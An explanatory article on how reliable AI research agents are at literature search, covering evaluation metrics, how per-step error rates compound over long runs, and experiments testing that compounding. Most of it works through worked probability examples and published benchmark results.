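# How reliable are AI research agents? Failures in literature search and the compounding of errors across steps

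## What a research agent does and how its failures are counted

A research agent is a large language model that repeatedly chooses and uses tools to carry out a research task. The usual tools are a search engine and a program that downloads pages; some agents can also run code. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and decides when the run ends. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the field, lists such products from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit.

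In retrieval-augmented generation, which predates research agents, a language model receives passages from a prepared collection and then answers, always in that order. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Deep Research*, describe agents as having a more flexible workflow with many steps, in which they can search again based on what they have just read. Each step involves a choice that can go wrong, and a single question can require dozens of steps. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, logged one agent on four sets of questions and found that it took between 42 and 62 steps per question on average.

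### From request to report

An agent asked to "find the papers that compare method A with method B and say which wins" first plans to find papers that test both methods, check what each one measured, and then weigh the results. It can write all its queries at once, which is fast, or one at a time, which lets it use what it learns along the way. For example, if the first paper it reads uses an older name for method B, only an agent that writes its queries one at a time can include that name in later searches.

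Yu and colleagues reduce the steps that follow to three actions: search, fetch and stop. In a search, the agent sends a query and gets back a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. The snippet is a short extract that is easy to mistake for the full document. It may say "A outperforms B" but leave out that this held on one small dataset. To learn that, the agent has to fetch the page and read it.

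Whatever the agent reads goes into its notes. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) treats these notes as a research state, made up of the current plan, the evidence so far and any intermediate work. The agent updates this state after every action and uses it to choose the next one, so a wrong entry carries into later steps.

The agent then has to decide when to stop, with no outside signal that the search is complete. If it has found eight comparisons and its last two queries turned up nothing new, there may be only eight, or those two queries may have been bad. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability to tell whether something doesn't exist or just hasn't been found yet as perhaps the most critical skill in exhaustive searching.

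Finally, the agent writes its report and attaches citations. Larger systems divide this work among several agents. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes a typical design, in which the system first confirms what the user wants and then creates a lead agent, which saves a plan to memory and assigns the searches to subordinate agents. The lead agent decides whether their findings are sufficient, and a separate agent then checks that every claim has a source. The full record of a run, with its reasoning, actions and observations in order, is called the trajectory.

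### Three kinds of system

Some agents return only a list of papers. PaSa, SPAR and PaperScout, which *ScholarQuest* (2026) compares with ordinary academic search engines, work this way. They would return the papers that compare A with B and leave the user to draw a conclusion. They can fail by missing papers or by returning the wrong ones.

Deep research agents return a cited report. They can fail in both of those ways, and they can also misread a table, ignore a paper with contrary findings, or cite a source that doesn't support the claim.

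End-to-end agents also design and run experiments. If asked about methods A and B, such an agent would run both on the same data and write up the result. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a test suite of more than 2,400 problems from the Allen Institute for AI, includes tasks of this kind. The agent receives a research question with a detailed description of the steps, and must deliver a report, the code and any other output. Because the description is so detailed, the tasks do little to test whether an agent can come up with a good idea.

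These categories have no sharp boundaries, and different papers define them differently. Several of the measurements below come from agents that resemble the paper-search agent but search the open web and return a list of facts instead of papers.

### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose there are 20 relevant papers on A and B. The agent returns 15 papers, of which 10 are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant papers that the agent found, here 10 of 20, or 50%. Precision is the share of the returned papers that are relevant, here 10 of 15, or about 67%.

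Either number is easy to inflate alone. An agent that returns 1,000 papers, with all 20 relevant ones somewhere among them, has a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%. The ordinary average of the two is a respectable-looking 51%. Evaluators therefore prefer F1, the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is about 57% for the agent with 15 papers but about 4% for the one with 1,000, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, here precision and recall.

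Many evaluations count only the top results. *Towards Recursive Self-Evolving Agentic Literature Retrieval* (2026), for instance, uses the first 20. If a topic has 50 relevant papers, even a perfect agent's recall in the top 20 cannot exceed 40%. Measuring recall also requires knowing all the relevant papers, and nobody does for a broad topic. Bragg and colleagues had exact answer sets for some queries, such as those about authors, venues and citations. For queries about a paper's content, they pooled the results of several deliberately lenient searches and multiplied the count by a factor between 2 and 10, so recall on those queries is measured against a rough estimate of the total.

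### Partial credit and full completion

A task with several steps also has two distinct success rates. The step success rate is the probability that the agent does one step correctly, given that the earlier steps were correct. The end-to-end success rate is the share of complete runs whose final result meets the whole specification.

Published evaluations often report something in between, an average of partial credit. Suppose the request about A and B has ten requirements. A run that meets nine of them scores 90% but fails any criterion that demands all ten. If each of 100 runs misses one requirement, the average is 90% and the end-to-end success rate is zero. If 90 runs are perfect and 10 achieve nothing, both rates are 90%. The end-to-end rate can't exceed the average, but how far below it falls depends on how failures cluster. Clustering also determines whether the multiplication rule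 (n independent steps all succeed with probability p to the power n) gives a fair estimate.

Real runs show the gap. Gupta and colleagues put 900 questions to web-searching systems, most of them needing several searches, and scored each set of answers by F1 and by whether it was exactly right. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, wrote 82 tasks like those a research intern might get, each with about six checks. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) graded agents on 70 consulting assignments. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, had agents turn live web research into slides, documents and spreadsheets. The table gives the best system's result, except in the consulting row, which covers all three agents tested.

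| Source | Partial credit | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | F1 of 81.9% | 66.1% of answer sets exactly right |
| Wang and colleagues | 89.7% of checks | 68.3% of tasks |
| *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* | 49–60% of checks | 13–16% of reports accepted |
| Gill and colleagues | about 35–70%, depending on the measure | under 3% of tasks |
| Bragg and colleagues, end-to-end tasks | about 70% of steps | 1% of runs |

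The rows shouldn't be ranked against each other, because the tasks differ, "complete" means different things (the consulting reports had to clear a quality threshold), and the last row comes from 2025 models. The gap within each row is more informative. In the second row, the best agent finished 68% of tasks and passed about 65% of the checks on the tasks it failed, so it passed roughly 89% of checks overall. Across all the agents that Wang and colleagues tested, failed runs still passed more than half of their checks (52% to 66%).

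A report with nine of its ten parts right is useful to someone who will check it anyway, but not to someone who forwards it unread. Partial credit also tends to weight all checks equally, even though some matter more than others. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to review a manuscript with fabricated data, in which every experimental result ended in the same digits. Most agents made sensible remarks about smaller flaws but missed the fabrication. Gill and colleagues likewise found that mistakes in layout and images could make a document unusable even when the agent had passed more than half of the other steps.

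Strict scoring can also distort results, because it gives a partly correct list the same zero as an entirely wrong one. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a leaderboard that tests newer models on Gupta and colleagues' questions, gives a point only for a complete list with no extras. The best configuration in August 2026, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, completed 574 of 745 questions, or 77%. One question asked which universities appeared in three different rankings. Five did, and the run on display named only two of them, Harvard and Yale. That answer had a precision of 100%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 57%, but it scored zero.

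### What the final answer leaves out

Suppose an agent correctly reports that A beats B. It may have compared the results carefully, or it may have read only three snippets, all from papers by A's inventors. It gets the same grade either way, though in the second case it would be wrong whenever the inventors are. Gupta and colleagues score only the submitted answer, and they concede that this can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

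It is also hard to tell from a wrong answer alone what caused it. In the university example, the query log shows that the agent never ran a separate search for one of the three rankings, but someone who saw only the answer might have guessed that it misread a table. Gupta and colleagues describe two other failures that would look much the same to someone who saw only the answers. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data it needed, could not open it, and stopped. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent identified the right countries for a question about freight, failed to find exact figures, and ranked the countries by its own estimates. GPT-5 Pro needs a tool that reads spreadsheets, but such a tool would not fix the Gemini agent's failure.

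Finding the fault requires examining the agent's trajectory. Yu and colleagues sort the errors they find there into two levels. System-level errors are technical failures, such as a malformed tool call, a dead link, or a page that blocks automated readers. Task-level errors occur while the system is working, when the agent relies on snippets, stops too early, repeats a vague query, overlooks a contradiction between sources, or fills a gap in the evidence with something plausible.

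### Who does the grading

When a question has a definite answer, graders compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. Even this comparison usually requires a language model, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) instructs the judging model to check only whether the two answers match, to allow a small margin of error in numbers, and not to try to solve the problem itself.

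A report has no single correct wording, so graders use a rubric, a list of what a good report should contain, ideally written by a subject expert. For A and B, it might require the largest head-to-head comparison and a mention of any paper that found the opposite. The rubrics in *DRACO* (2026) cover factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citation quality. Bragg and colleagues built part of theirs without experts, by having a model extract the important points from ten systems' answers and merge them into a checklist for each question. This is cheap and produces detailed lists, but it doesn't penalize the systems for omitting a point that all ten missed.

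Specialists can't read thousands of reports, so a language model generally applies the rubric too. Gill and colleagues combine model judges with fixed checks, for example on whether a title has the right colour, and their graders agreed with an expert on 82 of 100 decisions. Disagreement at that rate matters more for full completion than for partial credit, because one mistaken "fail" denies full completion to a run that got everything right. Wang and colleagues used only fixed tests, which give repeatable verdicts but rely heavily on matching patterns in the text, so a correct answer in unexpected words can fail.

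## How step success rates combine into end-to-end success

Suppose an agent can answer the question about methods A and B only if it finds the largest head-to-head comparison, reads its results table correctly and reports the result accurately. It finds the paper in 90% of runs. When it finds the paper, it reads the table correctly 95% of the time, and when it has done both, it reports the result accurately 90% of the time. It therefore completes all three steps correctly in about 77% of runs (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90).

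This is the chain rule of probability. For a run of n steps:

P(all n correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1) × … × P(step n correct, given all earlier steps)

The chain rule holds however the steps are related, because each factor takes the earlier steps into account. If every factor equals p, the product is p to the power n, which is the multiplication rule. In practice, people rarely know all n conditional rates, so they use one number, such as an agent's average accuracy on single steps, for every factor. This substitution introduces the multiplication rule's assumptions.

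| Step success rate | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

People often use figures like these to argue against long autonomous runs. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses the figures for 0.99 to argue that a model can look excellent on single steps and still be unfit for long workflows. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces the best-known version of the argument to a 2022 paper by the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun. In that version, the steps are tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, and the conclusion is that a long text will almost never be fully correct.

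### How long a run can be

The rule can also be solved for length. The number of steps at which success falls to s is

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If every step has to be right, an agent with a step success rate of 0.99 falls below 50% end-to-end success at 69 steps. At a rate of 0.95 this happens at 14 steps, and at 0.999 it happens at about 693. Yu and colleagues logged 42 to 62 steps per question, and over that many steps a rate of 0.99 would give an end-to-end success rate between 54% and 66%.

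The more reliable an agent has to be, the shorter the tasks it can be given. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies a version of the rule in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life, falling to about a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. The same ratios apply to steps. An agent with a success rate of p = 0.99 per step can take about 69 steps if the user accepts a 50% chance of success, 22 if the user wants 80%, and one if the user wants 99%.

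Under this formula, when p is close to 1, the number of steps at which end-to-end success falls to one half is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles that number. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 increases it from about three steps to between six and seven, while raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 increases it from 69 to 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A model could repeatedly double the length of task it completes half the time while its single-step score barely rose. Going from 10 steps to 20 requires p to rise from 93.3% to 96.6%, but going from 80 to 160 requires a rise from only 99.1% to 99.6%.

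This sensitivity also makes the rule hard to use for forecasting. An agent that makes two errors in a test of 200 steps has an estimated p of 0.99, but its true rate could easily be 0.98 or 0.995. Its chance of completing every step correctly would fall to about 50% after 34 steps at 0.98, or after 138 steps at 0.995.

### What the rule assumes

The multiplication rule assumes that every step is necessary, that failures are independent, that errors are never repaired and that only complete success counts. Using a single p also assumes that all steps are equally hard. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law. This section covers how the arithmetic changes when each assumption is dropped, and the next covers experiments that test independent compounding.

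Many of a research agent's steps aren't necessary, so the exponent should count only the things that have to go right, which may be far fewer than the actions in the log. If two different searches each have an independent 80% chance of finding a paper, at least one finds it 96% of the time. Requiring both to succeed would give 64%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the estimated end-to-end success rate is 82% for twenty steps and 45% for eighty, so taking the exponent from the log of a run with many retries makes the estimate much too low.

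Measuring task length in human minutes, as Ord does, avoids having to define a step but has a similar problem. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten open models, document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes could need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length needed 15 to 25.

Counting partial success changes the results even more. If a report has ten requirements, each met independently with probability 0.90, it meets all ten 35% of the time and at least nine 74% of the time. With 100 requirements at 0.99 each, the average score is 99% and the chance of a perfect report is 37%. Average partial credit doesn't decline with length as long as the success rate per step holds steady, so a system can keep a high score as tasks get longer even when almost none of its runs are fully correct.

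### Uneven steps

If an agent has a 70% chance of succeeding at each of ten independent steps, it completes all ten 2.8% of the time. If its success rate is 90% on five steps and 50% on the other five, the average is still 70%, but it completes all ten only 1.8% of the time. An agent that can't do one of the steps at all never completes the task, whatever its average.

Calculating end-to-end success from the average step score therefore gives too high a result whenever the steps differ. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten rates, gives the correct result. In the second case it is 0.67. A geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary average, and the two are equal only when all the rates are the same.

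The effect of uneven success rates across steps depends on how weak the weakest steps are. With five steps at 0.999 and five at 0.981, the average is 0.99 and the product is 90.4%, the same to one decimal place as for ten steps at 0.99. But research agents may well be much better at some stages than at others, and an overall accuracy figure hides that. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring each of the five decisions in a tax calculation separately and using the product of the five rates as a reference point. Separate scores also show where improvement would help most. Raising a step's success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the end-to-end rate by 1.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 multiplies the end-to-end rate by only 1.11.

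### Failures that cluster

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a fair coin to show how dependence between steps affects end-to-end success. Suppose both steps of a two-step run succeed when the coin lands heads and both fail when it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying their success rates predicts that a quarter of runs will succeed, but half do. If the first step instead needs heads and the second needs tails, each still succeeds half the time, but no run succeeds. An agent that stated 50% confidence at every step would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, so multiplying calibrated confidence scores for single steps doesn't guarantee a good estimate for the run.

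For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact result is

P(both correct) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With both rates at 0.9, this gives 81% when ρ is zero, 85.5% when it is 0.5 and 90% when it is 1. For longer runs the possible range is much wider. The end-to-end rate can't exceed the rate of the weakest step, and it can't be lower than 1 minus the sum of the error rates (or zero, if that is negative). Ten steps at 0.9 can therefore give anything from zero to 90%, and independence gives 35%. The earlier example of 100 runs that each miss one of ten requirements is the bottom of this range, and the one with 90 perfect runs and 10 worthless ones is the top.

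Positive correlation between steps seems likely in literature work because some topics are harder than others. If the work on A and B is old and scattered, the agent will probably struggle both to find the papers and to interpret them, while both steps are easy on a famous topic. Santos expects end-to-end accuracy to exceed the product of the step success rates when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and to fall below it when errors are spread out or arise in the handoffs between agents.

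Suppose that half of all tasks have a step success rate of 0.999 and the other half 0.981, for an average of 0.99. After 100 steps, 90% of the easy runs and 15% of the hard ones are still correct, or about 53% overall, whereas multiplying the average rate over 100 steps gives 37%. Variation between tasks therefore raises end-to-end success above what the average suggests, while variation between steps lowers it. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests chains of software operations, reports a success rate of 94.9% per segment. That rate predicts 35% success over twenty segments, but the observed rate was 72.7%, probably in part because tasks varied in difficulty and in part because the grading of long chains skipped some checks.

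Ord noted in a footnote that mixing tasks in this way also makes the agent's failure rate appear to fall as tasks get longer, even if it is constant within every task, because the hard tasks drop out early. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate after a new analysis found declining rates for every model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that a curve of success against task length can appear to show a declining failure rate even when it comes from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant or rising rate. Separating these explanations requires repeated runs of the same task.

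The same selection happens from step to step. At step 50, the runs that are still free of errors are disproportionately the easy ones, so they are more likely to get the next step right than the average run is. Lin and colleagues give the size of the difference:

conditional rate − overall rate = ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R)

Here p is the step's success rate across all runs, R is the share of runs with no error so far, and ρ is the correlation between getting this step right and having had no error before it. If p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1, the success rate on the next step among error-free runs is 95.7% when 90% of runs are still error-free, and 99.4% when only 20% are. Even such a weak correlation can make simply multiplying the step success rates badly wrong for long runs.

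### Whether correlation helps or hurts

*Beyond pass@1* reaches the opposite conclusion, that positively correlated errors make long runs succeed less often than the multiplication rule predicts. It correctly notes that correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps. But if the average number of failures stays the same, higher variance generally means more runs with no failures as well as more runs with many. For two steps with an error rate of ε each, the chance that both succeed is (1 − ε)² plus the covariance of the two failures, so a positive covariance always raises it. If two steps fail together in 10% of runs and never separately, both succeed in 90% of runs, which exceeds the paper's proposed upper limit of 75%.

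If no errors are repaired, a run fails at its first error. The agent may well go wrong again after that, but later errors don't lower the end-to-end success rate any further. Suppose step 1 succeeds 90% of the time, and step 2 succeeds 90% of the time after a success but only 50% of the time after a failure. The end-to-end rate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Across all runs, step 2 succeeds 86% of the time, so multiplying the two overall rates gives 77%, which is too low.

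The rule does overestimate success when steps get harder as the run goes on, which could happen as the agent's notes grow long, for example. Suppose an agent gets 90% of early steps right but only 80% of later ones, even when it has made no earlier mistakes. A run with one early step and one later step then succeeds 72% of the time, while the rule predicts 81% from the early rate. Someone who had measured p only on short tasks would miss this decline and might attribute the shortfall to correlated errors.

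The chain rule uses each step's success rate when all earlier steps were correct. Published step accuracies may measure something else. Sinha and colleagues, for instance, count a step as correct if the agent updates its state correctly, even if that state was already wrong. If earlier errors make later ones more likely, multiplying such figures will tend to make an agent look less reliable than it is.

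### Errors that get repaired

All of this treats one error as the end of the run. The simplest kind of repair is an immediate retry. Santos writes the step success rate after retries as

p + (1 − p) × d

where d is the probability that a check notices the error and a retry fixes it. At p = 0.95, a 50-step run succeeds 8% of the time without retries. If retries fix half of all errors, the step rate rises to 0.975 and the run succeeds 28% of the time. If they fix four in five, the step rate is 0.99 and the run succeeds 61% of the time. The formula covers only errors that a check can see. A dead link is easy to notice, but a misread number in a well-formed table entry usually isn't.

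Agents can also correct an error much later. An agent might note that A outperforms B because a snippet said so, and fix the note twenty steps later when it finally reads the paper. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe this with a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error but could still recover) or failed for good. At each step it moves as follows:

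| Current state | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the probability of a new error, r is the probability of recovery, and b is the probability that contamination becomes irreversible. Contamination might become irreversible, for example, when a research agent spends the rest of its budget on the wrong question.

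Wang, Wen and colleagues set the chance that a clean run picks up an error at each step (q) to 0.03 and the chance that a contaminated run fails (b) to 0.05. After one step, 97% of runs are clean and 3% are contaminated. In the second step, 3% of the clean runs pick up an error. With a recovery rate (r) of 0.25, 25% of the contaminated runs recover, 5% fail and 70% stay contaminated. That leaves 94.8% of all runs clean, 5.0% contaminated and 0.15% failed. Repeating the calculation up to step 100 gives the shares below. The paper reports the cases r = 0 and r = 0.25, and the middle rows follow from the same formula.

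| Recovery probability r | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 0.10 | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 6% | 36% |

With no recovery, the share of clean runs is 0.97 to the power 100, so the multiplication rule is a special case of this model. With r at 0.25, the share is twelve times as high, even though a clean agent makes errors at the same rate. Halving the error rate without adding recovery would raise the share only to 22%.

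The reason is that a contaminated run can recover before it fails, which happens with probability r / (r + b). At r = 0.25, only one error in six is fatal, so a 3% error rate does about as much damage as a 0.5% rate would without recovery. At r = 0.05, half of errors are fatal.

The contaminated column matters most to someone who receives a finished report, because a contaminated run can still deliver a complete, plausible report that contains an error. At r = 0, 11% of runs haven't failed by step 100, and more than half of those are contaminated. At r = 0.25, 64% haven't failed, and about one in eleven of those is contaminated.

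Recovery slows the decline but doesn't stop it. At r = 0.25 the clean share halves about every 150 steps, compared with every 23 steps without recovery, and after 1,000 steps it is about 1%. The decline is inevitable because the model includes a state that a run can't leave. Miranda's proposed alternative to LeCun's argument has only two states, on track and off track, and a run that goes off track has some chance of getting back. In such a model the share of runs on track settles at r / (q + r), which is 89% for q = 0.03 and r = 0.25, and stays there however long the run continues. Whether success must shrink toward zero therefore depends on whether some errors are irreversible.

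These probabilities are illustrative, not measured. The model also assumes that recovery is as likely fifty steps after an error as one step after it, which seems optimistic if the agent has since built an argument on the false claim. Wang, Wen and colleagues represent early, hidden errors with a small r, because an agent can't deliberately correct an error it hasn't noticed.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) estimates related chains from agents' logs, using reliability methods developed for ordinary software. It groups the recorded steps into states, counts how often one state follows another and how often each leads to success or failure, and then tests whether the current state alone is enough to predict the next one. Estimating q and r for a research agent would be harder, because a log records tool calls, retries and error codes but not the moment when a false claim gets into the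 notes. Someone has to find that moment by checking the notes against the sources.

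## Whether real agents follow the multiplication rule

Testing the multiplication rule requires making a task longer without changing anything else about it. This is rarely possible with research tasks, because a question that takes fifty searches usually differs from one that takes five in more than length. The cleanest tests therefore use artificial tasks, which look less like research but let a designer make every step equally hard and check each one with a program.

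### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. A run succeeds only if it contains no mistakes. Every step is therefore necessary, and correcting a mistake later does not make the run a success, as the multiplication rule assumes. The remaining question is whether the step success rate stays constant, which the rule also assumes.

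Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If accuracy per turn were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result. Applying the multiplication rule to the first-turn score would therefore have greatly overestimated how long the models could run without errors. The first turn is also a little easier than the rest, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number.

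Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because the model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of planted errors rose, the models did worse, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to the way language models learn to continue a text with whatever is most likely to come next, which after many mistakes is likely to include more of them.

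Self-conditioning can't explain why so few runs were perfect, because it begins only after the first mistake, when the run is no longer perfect. It matters more in ordinary research, where a report with one wrong figure is better than one with ten, and where an agent could still go back and fix a mistake. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect on GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer with web search and other tools.

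The result was different for reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct answers over likely continuations, or because the system deletes their earlier reasoning, so they start each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason. Asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

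The researchers then gave models many words at once and found the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six words. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the rule holds, these limits correspond to step success rates of 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 99.99% for GPT-5. The rates differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, but GPT-5's list was about 18 times as long. The calculation is rough because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time.

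### Following a hidden chain

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, makes the strongest claim for the rule. The study tests nine models on four artificial tasks. Three of the tasks resemble the running total: keeping account balances, tracking a variable's value, and applying a series of edits to a short string. In the fourth, the agent must follow a hidden chain for a set number of hops, and it can find each next point only by using a tool to inspect the current one.

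Mittal fitted three kinds of curve to the results. The geometric curve, which is the multiplication rule, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped off a cliff. The hidden chain produced the steepest decline. Seven of the nine models completed two hops every time, but none completed sixteen hops in more than a third of its runs. These are the results for four of the stronger models, with a last column that squares the success rate for 8 hops to get the rule's prediction for 16:

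| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops | 16 hops, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |

Success rates for three of the four models fell faster than the rule predicts. All the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 15 runs, so small differences could be due to chance. But if so, Qwen2.5-72B went from 13 successes to 2 where the rule predicts about 11, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

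Mittal reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the chance of failure rises during a run. But that average includes runs that had already gone wrong. If errors are mostly permanent, as Mittal also reports, average accuracy will fall even if error-free runs have a constant chance of failing at each step.

The study's forecasts have a different problem. From an average step success rate of 0.61, Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step tasks. The multiplication rule gives 2% for eight steps and almost zero for a hundred. Mittal may have made a separate projection for each model and task and then averaged the results. If half of the model-task combinations had a step success rate of 1 and the other half 0.22, the average would be 0.61, and half of all runs would still complete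 eight steps.

Mittal also tested whether the length of the conversation caused the decline, by giving models a shortened history with the same number of steps. Success then fell faster, which seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that deleting the history helps. The tasks may explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues' models kept a running total, so the latest total contained everything the next step needed. A model that edits a string or balances several accounts may still need intermediate work that a shortened history leaves out.

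The hidden chain resembles tracing a claim from a review to the paper it cites and then to the original data, because in both tasks the agent learns where to go next only from the document in front of it. But an agent tracing a claim can usually reach the same paper another way, such as by searching for its title, and the abstract may show that it has opened the wrong one. The models tested are also old or small. Two of the three proprietary ones, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, came out in 2024. Their collapse within sixteen steps is therefore weak evidence about current research agents. Even the agent that Yu and colleagues logged, built on a 30-billion-parameter model, took more than forty steps per question and still answered many correctly.

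### Longer tasks of a more realistic kind

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened practical tasks by inserting extra steps that an agent couldn't skip, or by joining several tasks into one. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Success rates generally held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after only a few additions on web tasks, and later on operating-system and database tasks.

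At 90% per subtask, the multiplication rule predicts success rates of 90%, 81%, 73% and 66% for one to four subtasks, so each added subtask lowers the rate by fewer percentage points than the one before. A plateau followed by a sharp drop suggests that something other than a constant error rate causes the later failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues point to bad plans and to instructions that the agent stops following as the run goes on. Anyone who estimates the step success rate from the plateau will greatly overestimate success on longer tasks.

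*Beyond pass@1* covers more models and includes web research. Its 396 tasks fall into four groups by how long they would take a person: up to 5 minutes (short), 5 to 30 minutes (medium), 30 minutes to 2 hours (long), and more than 2 hours (very long). A third of the tasks involve software, a third web research and a third document processing. Ten open models attempted each task three times with a standard harness. Their average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones.

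The paper argues that reliability declines faster than the rule predicts. Its main example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of short tasks. Assuming that long tasks have four times as many steps, the rule predicts 0.758 to the fourth power, or 33.0%, and the model completed 22.2%. Applying the same calculation to all ten models gives a different picture:

| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed | Very long tasks, observed |
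|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 43% | 44.4% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 30% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
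| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 8.1% |

Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the multiplication rule predicts, though some only narrowly. Even Qwen3 30B did better on very long tasks than the rule predicts for long ones. But if medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones, as the paper assumes, six of the ten models did worse on them than the rule predicts, one only slightly.

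The prediction also depends heavily on the assumed number of steps. Long tasks take people at least six times as long as short ones. If they also had six times as many steps, rather than four times as many, the prediction for Qwen3 30B would drop to 19%, and its actual result of 22.2% would be better than expected. Testing the rule properly would require knowing how many steps each task needs.

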